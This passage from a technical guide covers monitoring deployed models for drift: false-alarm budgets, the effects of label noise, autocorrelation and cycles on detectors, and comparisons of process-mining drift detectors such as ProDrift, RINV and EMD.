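An owner who can put a price on false alarms and on delay can calculate the budget. Suppose a false alarm costs C<sub>F</sub>, each message handled between a change and its alarm costs an extra C<sub>D</sub>, and real changes come about M messages apart. The average cost per message is then C<sub>F</sub>/γ for false alarms plus C<sub>D</sub> × ln γ/(D × M) for delay. The sum is smallest when

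γ = M × D × C<sub>F</sub> / C<sub>D</sub>

At this γ, the false alarms between one real change and the next cost as much as 1/D messages of delay. For a rise from 10% to 15%, 1/D is 82 messages, which contain about four extra errors. If a false alarm costs $200 in staff time and each error costs $50, the owner should accept about one false alarm for every real change. If real changes are 10,000 messages apart, γ is then about 10,000. If each error costs $1 instead, the owner should accept one false alarm for every 50 real changes.

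The owner will have to guess most of these numbers, but rough guesses are enough. If γ is ten times too high, the delay increases by only about 190 messages. Setting γ far too low is worse because it multiplies the false alarms. The formula also leaves out the risk that people stop reading frequent alarms, so it makes sense to round γ up.

The owner should also base the budget on small changes, because they can do more damage in total than large ones. With γ = 10,000 and the delays in the table, a rise in the error rate to 30% causes about 12 extra errors before the alarm, a rise to 15% causes about 38, and a rise to 12.5% causes about 71. A large rise does more harm per message, but the monitor detects it much sooner.

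## Keeping noise from hiding or imitating a change

The window sizes and delays calculated above assume that every label is right and that each observation is independent of the one before. Real streams rarely meet either condition. Wrong labels make a change look smaller than it is, so a monitor detects it late or not at all. Outages, gaps in the data, weekly cycles and runs of similar messages can shift the measurements and cause false alarms even when the model hasn't changed.

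### How wrong labels hide a change

Suppose a share η of the spam filter's labels is wrong, at random. The filter appears to make an error either when it really errs and the label is right, with probability e(1 − η), or when it is correct and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)η. Adding these gives the observed error rate:

e<sub>obs</sub> = e(1 − 2η) + η

If 10% of labels are wrong, a true rise from 10% to 15% looks like a rise from 18% to 22%. The rise shrinks from 5 points to 4, and chance variation grows because the observed rates are closer to 50%. The table uses the observed rates in the earlier formulas for the size of a fixed window and for the delay of CUSUM with one false alarm in 10,000 messages.

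| Wrong labels | Observed rise | Observations per window | CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% to 15% | 1,660 | 753 |
| 10% | 18% to 22% | 3,810 | 1,790 |
| 20% | 26% to 29% | 8,460 | 4,030 |
| 40% | 42% to 43% | 93,400 | 45,000 |

An owner who knows η can calculate the true error rate as (e<sub>obs</sub> − η)/(1 − 2η). This correction doesn't make a change easier to detect, because dividing by 1 − 2η enlarges the random variation by the same factor as the change.

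More or better labels help. If three people label each message independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 10% per person to 2.8%, and each window needs about 2,130 messages instead of 3,810. But that takes 6,390 labels, so an owner with plenty of traffic does better to label more messages once each. Triple labelling makes sense when traffic is scarce and labels are cheap.

*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) flipped up to 40% of the labels in an artificial stream with one sudden drift. At the highest noise level, the drift no longer caused a sudden drop in measured accuracy. This is consistent with the formula, by which only a fifth of a true change is still visible at 40% noise.

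Automatic filters for bad labels have a mixed record. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) flipped 5% to 20% of labels in seven datasets and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between its classifier with and without a noise filter. It did not count alarms.

A rise in the share of wrong labels can also look like a change in the model's behaviour, as with the careless contractor in the earlier example. Relabelling a small random sample by hand would reveal this.

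### Small samples and missing data

If the threshold doesn't depend on the sample size, chance variation can cause constant false alarms in small batches. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from an unchanged table of income data and tested them with the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring. PSI sorts values into bins and adds up (a − b) × ln(a/b) over the bins, where a and b are the bin's shares of the new data and the reference data. With the usual threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200.

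With ten bins, PSI on unchanged data averages roughly 9/n for a batch of n observations. For a batch of 50, that average is 0.18, only slightly below a threshold of 0.2. An owner can use larger batches or set a higher threshold for small ones. Singh also reports that correcting for the number of columns reduced false alarms in other tests, but the detailed results for batches of 50 to 200 show the same number with and without the correction.

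Missing data can produce jumps that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the owner tracks how often the filter is right about messages in a language that makes up 1% of the mail. About 37% of windows of 100 messages contain none in that language, so the rate for those windows is 0/0. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that software usually replaces 0/0 with 0 or 1, which adds artificial steps to the chart. They recommend reporting no value instead.

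*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitors dialogues with language models over windows of 10 to 30 turns and handles gaps in a similar way. A missing value doesn't enter the window or push an old value out. This delays detection, because if half the values are missing, a window of 20 values covers about 40 turns.

Skipping gaps doesn't help if the missing labels differ from the rest. If users report only errors and the report button breaks, the measured error rate falls to zero. The owner therefore also needs to monitor how many reports arrive.

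### When neighbouring observations are alike

Observations close together in time often resemble each other. *Learning from Data Streams* gives the Electricity dataset, a common benchmark, as an obvious example. Suppose the correlation between the filter's results is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for results two places apart, 0.125 for results three places apart, and so on. In a long window, the variance of the mean is then 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3 times as large as for independent results.

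The standard deviation is √3 = 1.73 times as large, so a threshold that should be 3.09 standard deviations above zero is only 1.78 above it. A test meant to give false alarms in 0.1% of comparisons gives them in about 3.7%. For a correlation of ρ that falls off in the same way, the variance grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between neighbours | Variance multiplied by | False alarms per comparison |
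|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 15% |

Autocorrelation also changes the mean time between false alarms. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) warns that standard calculations give the wrong average run length for such data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that the usual definitions of drift need major changes, because dependence between observations strongly affects which ones a monitor sees. For instance, if spammers run one campaign for a month and then switch to another, the windows before and after the switch will differ even if spammers have always switched campaigns like this.

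The most direct remedy is to allow for the extra variance. With a correlation of 0.5, windows three times as long (about 5,000 messages) restore both the 0.1% false alarm rate and the 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%.

Another remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) models a classifier's error rate as a series whose values depend on earlier ones, and reports a very low false alarm rate on 11 datasets. Monitoring prediction errors still requires more data, though. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive values, the random variation drops to 87% of its original size, but a lasting shift of 5 points soon shows up as only 2.5 because the predictions adjust for half of it. The windows therefore still have to be about three times as long as independent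 values would need.

Block permutation doesn't require a model of the dependence. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the observations between the two windows many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Shuffling single messages breaks up runs of similar messages, so the shuffled differences come out too small and the test raises too many alarms. Block permutation shuffles whole days instead. But two windows of five days allow only 252 arrangements, so the false alarm rate can't be set below 0.4%. A rate of 0.1% requires at least seven days in each window. The days must also be nearly independent.

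Replaying a record of normal behaviour to set the threshold also accounts for dependence if the record stays in its original order. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* does this with unchanged dialogues and picks the most sensitive threshold that stays within a set false alarm rate. Prati and de Faria found that, on two real streams, thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarm rates of 68% to 99% when the data ran in their original order. Thresholds set on the original order removed these false alarms but left almost no power to detect a change. This may be because the past of a real stream contains changes that raise the threshold.

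A threshold that works on one stretch of data may also fail on the next. Oda rebuilt WATCH, a monitor for deployed models, and tuned it to raise no false alarms on a set of unchanged streams. It then raised false alarms on two of five other unchanged streams at every threshold Oda tried. An owner should therefore hold back part of the record to check the threshold.

### Daily and weekly cycles

A fixed model's performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no lasting trend. Regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance over time and moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. They suggest that the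 provider may save computing power when demand is high, but they couldn't observe this directly. They tested only one task on one model, and the pattern combines six weak cycles, so its exact size is uncertain. A monitor that compared scores from a peak with scores from a trough could report a difference of this size as drift.

The usual remedy is to compare each hour with the same hour and weekday in earlier weeks. At 10,000 messages a day, four weeks give about 1,670 reference messages for each hour of the week, which is enough for the windows in the spam example. At 100 messages a day, they give about 17, which is far too few. An owner whose model gets little traffic can use windows of one or more whole weeks. Every window then contains each hour and weekday equally often, so the weekly cycle cancels out. However, a fault takes days to fill a window that long.

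*Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* compares two reference periods on simulated customers whose activity followed the seasons but never truly declined. Its rule flagged a customer whose activity had at least halved from the reference period. When the reference was the previous six months, the share of false flags rose from below 0.01% without seasons to 27.3% with the strongest seasons. When the reference was the same months a year earlier, the share never exceeded 0.03%. The year-earlier reference also caught 90.5% of the real declines that the experiment added, compared with 82.0% for the previous six months.

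This method needs 18 months of history before it can flag anyone, compared with 12 for the other method. It also misses a decline that has since levelled off, as does any method with a sliding reference. For weekly cycles, a frozen reference made up of several accepted weeks avoids this problem.

Some cycles come from a changing mix of cases. Suppose the filter gets 15% of spam and 5% of good messages wrong. If spam makes up 40% of the mail on weekdays and 60% at weekends, the overall error rate moves between 9% and 11% even though neither of the two rates changes. Tracking them separately removes this cycle but requires more labels. In Prati and de Faria's tests, a detector that tracked them separately raised no excess false alarms when the shares of the classes shifted, while detectors based on the overall error rate did.

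### Medians and trimmed means

Outliers distort averages. If the filter errs 10% of the time on six days and 60% of the time on the day of a server failure, the week's average is 17%, which looks worse than the lasting rise to 15% that the owner wants to detect. The median of the seven daily rates is still 10%, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest days.

A median needs a series of rates or scores to work on. If each answer is instead recorded as 0 for correct or 1 for wrong, the median stays at 0 until more than half the answers are wrong, so it would miss a rise in the error rate from 10% to 40%. For normally distributed values in a long window, a median also needs about 57% more observations than a mean to be equally precise. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom tenth of values needs only about 6% more, but it protects against fewer outliers than a median does.

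Taking the median of the last seven days filters out up to three bad days, whatever their cause, but delays detection of a permanent change until the fourth day.

*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to separate outliers from drift by waiting for one more observation. The system predicts a number and records the error of each prediction. If one error is unusually large and the next is normal, the system treats the first as an outlier and keeps it out of the drift detector. If the next is also large, the detector counts the first as evidence of drift. The system also fits its prediction model with methods that limit the influence of extreme values, such as Huber regression, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. Otherwise, outliers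 could distort the model enough to hide a real drift.

In tests on artificial streams that changed every 1,000 observations, the share of correct alarms from detectors such as ADWIN and KSWIN fell as outliers became more common. The new system kept a higher F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found. But the test added each outlier independently, which suits a rule that waits for one observation; the rule would not filter out two outliers in a row. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may at first treat the start of a gradual drift as an outlier.

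### Waiting for a change to persist

A persistence filter raises an alarm only if the test statistic stays above its threshold for some time. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes a simple version for a model that detects surges of liquid in pipelines. A counter goes up by one after each positive result and returns to zero after a negative one, and the system raises an alarm when the counter reaches κ. This delays every alarm by at least κ − 1 samples. The paper also suggests taking a majority vote over recent results, or using a high threshold to start an alarm and a lower one to end it, which stops the alarm from repeatedly switching on and off. Researchers apply a similar filter to oscillating test results on business process logs.

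Persistence filters remove fewer false alarms when windows overlap. Suppose an owner tests the latest 1,000 messages against a long frozen reference after every 100 new messages, so that each test shares 900 messages with the previous one. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per test, a false alarm will repeat in the next test about 44% of the time, so requiring two positive tests in a row removes only a little over half of the false alarms. If the windows didn't overlap and the messages were independent, only 0.1% of false alarms would repeat, but the owner would have to wait for 1,000 new messages before the second test.

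If random variation is the only problem, testing one longer window usually works better than requiring two separate windows to pass over the same wait. For a change that shifts the mean of one window by three standard deviations, with a combined false alarm rate of 0.1%, requiring two separate windows to pass a lower threshold detects the change 76% of the time, while a single test on both windows together detects it 88% of the time. Requiring two windows to pass works better when short bursts are the problem, because one extreme burst can raise the average of a long window but can't make two separate windows positive.

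Persistence filters do harm when they remove real changes. Suppose the detection window holds 500 messages, the reference is long and frozen, and the threshold is 4.2 percentage points. If a fault raises the error rate from 10% to 20%, the expected difference exceeds the threshold once the window contains 210 messages from the fault, and stays above it until fewer than 210 remain. For a fault that lasts L messages, the expected difference therefore stays above the threshold for about L + 80 messages. If the owner requires the difference to stay above the threshold for 500 messages, the filter removes most faults shorter than about 420 messages. It also removes some longer ones, because a run of messages with few errors by chance can bring the difference below the threshold and reset the counter.

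A rule that raises an alarm only after errors have continued for a fixed time can miss severe faults that come and go. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, describes a service that fails completely for 5 minutes out of every 10. A rule that requires 10 minutes of continuous errors never raises an alarm, although each failure uses almost 12% of the errors the service is allowed in a month. With a fixed waiting time of an hour, a total failure also takes as long to raise an alarm as an error rate barely above the limit.

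Google therefore advises against such waiting times and recommends checking a long and a short window together. One of its rules raises an alarm if the error rate is above 14.4 times the permitted level over both the last hour and the last five minutes. Brief, mild problems don't push the long window's error rate over this threshold, but a severe failure does so within minutes. The short window ends the alarm soon after the problem stops.

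### Tests with added noise

Few experiments vary the noise and report missed changes and false alarms separately. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) does both. It added random noise of different strengths to its signals, and its detector found 91.54% of the drifts, with a false alarm rate of 1.23% on signals without drift. The detector found nearly all shifts in the mean or the variance at every noise level, but the false alarms occurred mostly at the noisier levels.

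*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) likewise reports that noise did not affect how well detectors found drift in time, whether they monitored errors or the data. These findings are consistent with the calculation for wrong labels, because noise adds few messages to the necessary window when the change is large. If the filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 50%, flipping 10% of the labels increases the window from about 41 messages to 74. If the error rate rises only to 15%, the same noise adds more than 2,000 messages.

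Small changes in noisy data are much harder to detect. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive forest that quickly corrects its own errors. They found that monitors that add up evidence over time couldn't detect rises of less than 12 percentage points in the error rate without exceeding the permitted false alarm rate. On series with volatile noise, the monitors failed mainly by raising many false alarms.

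Benchmarks often leave out these difficulties. Khan and Sadaoui warn that a moving average reacts to noise if it gives recent results too much weight. But their artificial test streams contain no noise, so their experiments with known drifts can't show how much this matters. Cerqueira and colleagues use real data but shuffle it to remove any existing changes before adding drifts. The shuffling also removes cycles and dependence, so a detector that does well in their benchmark may still raise many false alarms on the same data in its original order.

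## Windows and noise in business process logs

When a bank handles a loan application, its software records each step, such as receiving the form, checking the applicant's credit and approving or rejecting the loan. In process mining, the sequence of steps for one application is a trace, and all the traces form an event log. If staff start to skip the credit check, later traces differ from earlier ones. Researchers look for such changes by comparing a reference window of traces with a detection window. A language model that completes tasks by calling software tools in sequence leaves a similar record, so the results are also relevant to some deployed models.

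Event logs are hard for the window method because each observation is a whole sequence instead of a single right or wrong answer. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (Sato, de Freitas and colleagues, 2021) concludes that detectors from data mining don't work directly on event logs, because processes contain choices, loops and steps that run in parallel. Event logs are convenient for testing, though, because researchers can plant changes in simulated ones. They simulate a few thousand traces from a process model, alter the model, simulate more traces and join the two sets, so they know exactly where the change is. Nobody has a complete list of the changes in a real log, so a correct alarm for an unlisted change would count as false. *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection* (Adams, Pitsch and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves real logs out of its comparison.

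### Turning traces into counts

Counting how often each exact sequence occurs is the most obvious way to compare two windows, but it works badly when steps run in parallel, because their order varies by chance. If five steps can happen in any order, there are 120 possible sequences, and a window of 100 traces would contain about 68 of them, most only once.

Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, solve this by converting traces into runs, which ignore the order of parallel steps. Their detector, ProDrift, treats steps b and c as parallel if each directly follows the other somewhere in the window. The traces abcd and acbd then become the same run: a, then b and c in either order, then d. In their tests, runs gave consistently better accuracy than raw traces. But one example of each order is enough, so a single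 pair of events recorded in the wrong order can make two steps look parallel throughout a window.

Lu, Chen and Poon (2021), in *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams*, instead count directly-follows relations, which are pairs of consecutive steps in a trace. The trace abcd contains the pairs ab, bc and cd. They argue that when traces vary a lot, runs provide too few observations for a reliable test, because each trace counts as only one observation. Pairs provide more observations, but those from the same trace aren't independent, so three pairs carry less information than three separate traces.

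Counting pairs of adjacent steps also misses links between steps that are further apart. Suppose half of all traces are amc and half are bmd, and after a change half are amd and half are bmc. Every trace is now different, but the pairs am, bm, mc and md are as common as before.

Once the traces are turned into counts, an ordinary statistical test can compare the windows. Suppose the reference window holds 60 runs that end in approval, 30 in rejection and 10 in manual review, and the detection window holds 45, 30 and 25. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the expected counts in each window is the average of the two windows, which is 52.5, 30 and 17.5. The chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all six counts, which gives 8.57. With three kinds of run, an unchanged process gives a value at least this high about 1.4% of the time. This probability is the p-value,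 and ProDrift treats a p-value below 5% as a sign of change. The G-test, which Lu and colleagues use, adds up 2 × observed × ln(observed/expected) and gives almost the same result here, 8.79.

The chi-square test is unreliable when many expected counts are small. A common rule allows at most 20% of them to be below 5, so the minimum window size grows with the variety of the traces. If a process has 20 distinct, equally common runs, each window needs at least 100 traces.

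### How long the windows should be

*Dealing With Concept Drifts in Process Mining*, an early study by Bose, van der Aalst and colleagues, shows how window size affects change detection in a simulated log of insurance claims. The log contained five versions of the process, with 1,200 traces each. For each pair of activities, Bose and colleagues calculated the J-measure, which measures how well the occurrence of one activity predicts whether the other will soon follow. They tried windows of 150, 300, 450 and 600 traces, averaged the p-values over all pairs and plotted the result for an analyst to inspect for dips. The plot was very noisy with windows of 150 traces and became smoother as the windows grew. They did not count false alarms, so the experiment shows only the direction of the effect.

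The choice of measurement also affected which changes were detected. In another test, Bose and colleagues recorded only how many activities always, sometimes or never followed each activity. These counts revealed three of the four changes, while the J-measure revealed all four.

Maaradji and colleagues measured the effect of window size more precisely. They started with a loan application process of 15 activities and altered it in 18 ways, such as adding a step, making a step optional or swapping two steps. For each alteration they built four logs, of 2,500 to 10,000 traces, that switched between the original and the altered process nine times. The resulting 72 logs had changes 250 to 1,000 traces apart.

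ProDrift detected changes more slowly and less accurately when its window was too short. With a fixed window of 25 traces, its F-score was only about 0.45 and its average delay was 110 traces, excluding the shortest logs. A window this small often contained 5 to 10 different runs, which left only 2.5 to 5 traces per run, too few for the chi-square test. The F-score exceeded 0.9 with windows of at least 75 traces, and the delay was about 40 traces with any window of 50 or more. Maaradji and colleagues found the best balance at 100 traces.

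Windows of 150 traces worked well on the longer logs but missed some changes in the logs of 2,500 traces. Changes in those logs were only 250 traces apart, while the two windows together covered 300, so ProDrift sometimes reported two changes as one. The average delay on these logs fell only because some alarms came before the change they were matched to.

A window of 100 traces is much smaller than the 1,660 messages needed to detect a rise in the spam filter's error rate from 10% to 15%, probably because the planted changes are larger. If a new step becomes compulsory, for example, every run after the change contains a step that no earlier run had.

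Changes in how often a process takes each branch are more like the change in the spam filter, and ProDrift handled them much worse. With windows of 100 traces, it raised many false alarms on these logs. Maaradji and colleagues attribute the false alarms to chance variation, since a branch that cases take half the time can easily appear in 40% or 60% of a window. About 6% of windows this size are at least that uneven. A fixed window of 200 traces raised the F-score to 0.98. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because half of every log comes from the original process, which caused few false alarms in most of the other logs.

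### A window that follows the variety of the traces

ProDrift can also adjust its own window. Maaradji and colleagues took the idea from ADWIN, but their rule is different. Each time a new trace arrives, ProDrift counts the distinct runs in the two windows together and applies

next size = current size × (distinct runs now / distinct runs before)

If the two windows hold 200 traces with 20 distinct runs, and the next trace adds a 21st, the windows grow to 210 traces in total. If the number of distinct runs falls, the windows shrink. The aim is to have enough traces per distinct run for the chi-square test without waiting for more than necessary.

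When the window started at 25 traces, this rule raised the F-score from about 0.45 to 0.85 and cut the delay from 110 traces to 28. When it started at 100, the rule improved the F-score for 16 of the 18 alterations and the delay for 12. Maaradji and colleagues say that the adjustment evens out the effect of the starting size, but it seems to do so only partly, because fixed windows of 100 traces still had a better F-score than adaptive windows that started at 25. The rule keeps the ratio of traces to distinct runs roughly constant, so a window that starts with too few traces per distinct run tends to keep too few.

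The rule doesn't depend on how large a change the owner wants to detect. A process with two equally common runs has little variety, so the rule may keep its windows short, but detecting a shift in their shares from 50% to 60% requires about 940 traces per window by the earlier formula.

### How long a difference has to last

ProDrift runs a test at the 5% level after every trace, so it needs an oscillation filter, which requires the p-value to stay below 5% for φ tests in a row before ProDrift reports a change. Maaradji and colleagues tried values of φ from the full window size, w, down to w/11. The best value was w/3, and results were similar down to w/5. The filter removed real changes when φ = w, and false alarms became more common below w/5.

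Setting φ = w is too strict because the difference between two adjacent windows stays near its full size only briefly after a sudden change. The difference takes w tests to reach its full size and another w to disappear. It stays above half its full size for w tests, and above five sixths for w/3 tests. A filter of w tests therefore passes a change only if the test can detect the difference at half its full size, while a filter of w/3 tests also passes changes that the test can detect only above five sixths.

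The published delays seem to leave out the time the filter takes. According to the pseudocode, ProDrift dates each alarm to the trace at which the p-value first fell below 5%, although it can't raise the alarm until φ tests later. This would explain how windows of 150 traces, with a filter of 50 tests, could have a delay of only about 40 traces. Someone who used ProDrift with windows of 100 on a live process would wait another 32 traces, so the real delay would be about 70.

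To recognise gradual drift, ProDrift also checks whether the traces between two alarms look like a mixture of those before the first alarm and those after the second. Suppose a run makes up 80% of traces before the first alarm, 50% between the two and 20% after the second. A half-and-half mixture fits this run, and if the same proportions fit all the other runs, ProDrift reports one gradual drift instead of two sudden ones.

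On 18 logs with gradual transitions of 500 traces, ProDrift's F-score was about 0.8 for most alterations, with a delay of about 100 traces. The F-score was below 0.7 for three alterations, including changes in branching frequency, which the filter often removed. Shortening the filter from a fifth to a tenth of the window size raised the F-score for these changes to 0.66, but only 55% of the reported drifts were then correct. ProDrift reported no gradual drifts on the 72 logs that contained only sudden ones.

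Maaradji and colleagues then tried ProDrift on 4,509 car insurance claims from 13 months at a large Australian insurer. It raised three alarms, at traces 1,769, 1,911 and 3,763. A business analyst at the company matched them to one major and two minor releases of the claims software. ProDrift used larger windows for the first two alarms (131 and 143 traces) than for the third (109) because the claims varied more before the company automated some of the work. On a second log, ProDrift reported one gradual drift, which the analyst matched to a trial requiring selected customers to use the insurer's preferred repairer.

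This is useful evidence that the alarms can correspond to real events, but it is weakened because the analyst saw the alarms before looking for explanations. One person's confirmation also doesn't show how many changes ProDrift missed. The first two alarms were only 142 traces apart, about one window length, so the second could have been a repeat alarm for the first change and matched a minor release by chance.

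### Adding and removing events at random

The logs with planted changes described above had no deliberately added noise. Lu and colleagues added noise to 68 of the 72 logs, leaving out the four with changes in branching frequency because their method can't detect them. They randomly added or removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the events and made ten versions of each log for each kind and level of noise. This gave 4,148 logs, including the clean ones.

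Their method looks for pairs of steps that are new:

1. It slides a reference window along the log and checks whether the next event creates a directly-follows relation that the window doesn't contain.
2. If so, it places a detection window after the reference window and compares all the relations in the two with a G-test. It also checks that the new relation contributes to the difference.
3. It repeats the test with both windows shifted backwards and forwards, and reports a change only if every test is positive.
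4. It then searches the log from end to start, because a relation that disappears looks like a new one in reverse.

At the default setting, the windows shift by up to half their length in each direction, so the test has to detect the change even when only half the difference is visible. The equivalent filter made ProDrift miss changes, but Lu and colleagues used windows of 1,500 events, which hold far more observations than 100 runs. The method is designed for complete logs and searches backwards from later events, which a live monitor wouldn't have yet.

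The new method was compared with another version of ProDrift, which counts relations between activities instead of runs. On clean logs, when alarms within 50 traces of a change counted as correct, the new method had an average F-score of 0.88 and ProDrift 0.58. When alarms had to be within 10 traces, the scores were 0.85 and 0.21. On noisy logs, the new method scored 0.80 at the 50-trace tolerance and 0.57 at the 10-trace tolerance, where ProDrift scored zero in most cases. Across all the logs, 97% of the new method's alarms were within 50 traces of a real change, compared with 30% of ProDrift's.

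The gap probably exaggerates the new method's advantage. Lu and colleagues chose their own method's settings after testing 24 combinations on the same logs, but for ProDrift they followed its documentation for clean logs and used its defaults for noisy ones. The narrow tolerance also favours a method that identifies the exact event at which new behaviour starts. A detector that has to accumulate evidence in its window can correctly detect a change but place it more than 10 traces too late.

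The new method was fairly insensitive to its settings. Lu and colleagues varied the window size from 500 to 3,000 events and the number of repeated tests from a fifth to half of the window size. The number of tests made little difference. The F-score fell when windows exceeded 1,000 events, because the windows became longer than the distance between changes in the shortest logs. Window size mattered much less when those logs were excluded.

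Added events harmed detection more than removed ones. If a change will make step d follow step a, and noise inserts d after a shortly before the change, the method may mistake the inserted event for the start of the change and report the change too early. An added event is more likely to cause this because it can be any activity and creates two new pairs, one with the step before it and one with the step after. Removing an event creates only one new pair, from two steps that were already close together. Lu and colleagues consider such coincidences the largest influence on their results. The coincidences also help explain why the F-score on noisy logs fell so much at the narrower tolerance.

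The method found the same change in each of five real logs of travel expenses at Eindhoven University of Technology. The backward search placed it between 19 and 22 December 2017, when the old behaviour last occurred, and the forward search placed it on 6 or 7 January 2018, when the new behaviour began. This agrees with the documentation, since the university had treated 2017 as a pilot year and changed the process for 2018.

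### Comparing many methods on the same logs

Authors usually test their own method on logs and settings they chose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. Adams and colleagues ran nine methods, with many settings for each, on 90 simulated logs, for 23,670 runs in all. The 90 logs did not include any of the 72 loan logs. An alarm could count as correct if it was within about 200 traces of a change. The table shows six of the methods.

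| Method | F-score | Delay in traces | Recall by type of change | Spread across settings | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINV | 0.86 | 54 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| EMD | 0.83 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| J-measure | 0.79 | 53 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| J-measure, adaptive window | 0.75 | 67 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| LCDD | 0.67 | 26 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| ProDrift | 0.60 | 18 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

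RINV and LCDD look for directly-follows relations that appear or disappear. EMD compares whole traces using the earth mover's distance, which is how much one window's mix of traces would have to change to match the other's. The spread is the interquartile range of a score that combines accuracy, delay and recall, so a low spread means the choice of settings matters little. The last column compares this score on noisy logs with the score on clean ones, where 1 means no loss.

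No method did well on everything. ProDrift had the shortest delay, but this was measured only on the changes it found, and it missed most types of change. RINV had the best F-score but lost 40% of its combined score with noise, because it records only whether a relation is present, and one wrong event can interrupt a long stable period. EMD had the best overall balance, although it was the slowest to run. It was also the only method to detect any cases of two parallel branches becoming synchronised, a change that depends on links between distant steps. Two of the researchers, Brockhoff and van der Aalst, had helped develop EMD, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

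Results tended to vary less for methods with few settings. EMD and ProDrift need only a window size and a step size, while LCDD needs two window sizes and a minimum stable period, and its results varied the most. Low variation doesn't imply good results, since ProDrift's spread was among the smallest but its recall was poor.

An adaptive window does not always improve detection. Martjushev and colleagues proposed an adaptive version of the J-measure method in 2015. It tests smaller windows around a low p-value to locate the change, and enlarges the window when the p-value is high to skip stable stretches. Its F-score was slightly lower than that of the fixed version, and its delay was 14 traces longer. Adams and colleagues suspect that the window grew too much during stable periods. An adaptive window with a different measurement found no changes at all. Sato and colleagues note that window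 size settings still affect the results of adaptive methods. Martjushev's method, for example, needs a minimum and a maximum window size.

An owner should expect worse results than those in the table, because Adams and colleagues report each method's best F-score and shortest delay across all settings, and the two may come from different settings. Readers should also be cautious about the figures above 1 in the last column. Adams and colleagues point out that many methods are built to tolerate noise, which explains why the scores didn't fall but doesn't explain why they rose. Differences of a few per cent may well be chance.

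### Detecting changes in an image of the log

In *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, Kraus and van der Aa (2025) replace the statistical test with a computer vision model. They divide a log into 200 windows, count the directly-follows relations in each and calculate how similar every window is to every other. They turn the resulting 200 by 200 grid into an image, where a sudden change appears as a corner where two blocks of similar windows meet on the diagonal. They trained an object detection model on 40,000 simulated logs to recognise such patterns.

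They tested it on 7,500 more logs, half of which had noise in 30% or 60% of the traces. The table gives the F-scores when alarms within 5% of a log's length (360 traces in an average log) counted as correct.

| Method | No noise | 30% of traces noisy | 60% of traces noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| RINV | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| LCDD | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| ProDrift | 0.67 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
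| EMD | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| J-measure | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Noise hardly affected the image-based method, EMD or the J-measure, but ProDrift found almost no changes when the logs contained any noise. A likely reason is that a randomly inserted event usually creates a run that occurs nowhere else. If 30 of the 100 traces in a window are unique, most of the expected counts are far too small for the chi-square test. The unique runs may also make ProDrift's windows grow until they cover several changes.

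These results match Adams and colleagues' findings that EMD and the J-measure tolerate noise and that RINV and ProDrift don't, but the two studies differ on LCDD. They share an evaluation framework, so a fault in the framework's version of a method could affect both.

The image-based method had an advantage in this test because the same program generated its training logs and the test logs, with the same levels of noise. It also did best on 115 logs from other sources, with an F-score of 0.92 at the same tolerance, compared with 0.79 for EMD. However, those logs contained only sudden changes, and Kraus and van der Aa chose the number of windows that worked best on those logs, as they did with the other methods' settings.

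On the 7,500 test logs, the image-based method's F-score varied by about 5 percentage points between 100 and 300 windows. The other logs were shorter, averaging about 1,700 traces, and 70 windows of about 24 traces each worked best. ProDrift couldn't work with fixed windows of 25 traces, but the image-based method can use windows this small because it compares each one with all the others rather than relying on a single noisy comparison. With 100 to 160 windows, it missed more changes, partly because many changes fell near the middle of a window and the method dates them to the window's start, which put some alarms outside the tolerance.

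The evidence on false alarms is unclear. Kraus and van der Aa report a recall of 1.00 for logs without drift, which means the method raised practically no alarms on them, but they also write that it wrongly detected a drift in one in ten of these logs. Like the method of Lu and colleagues, it needs a complete log, so an owner could use it to review the past few months but not directly as a live alarm.

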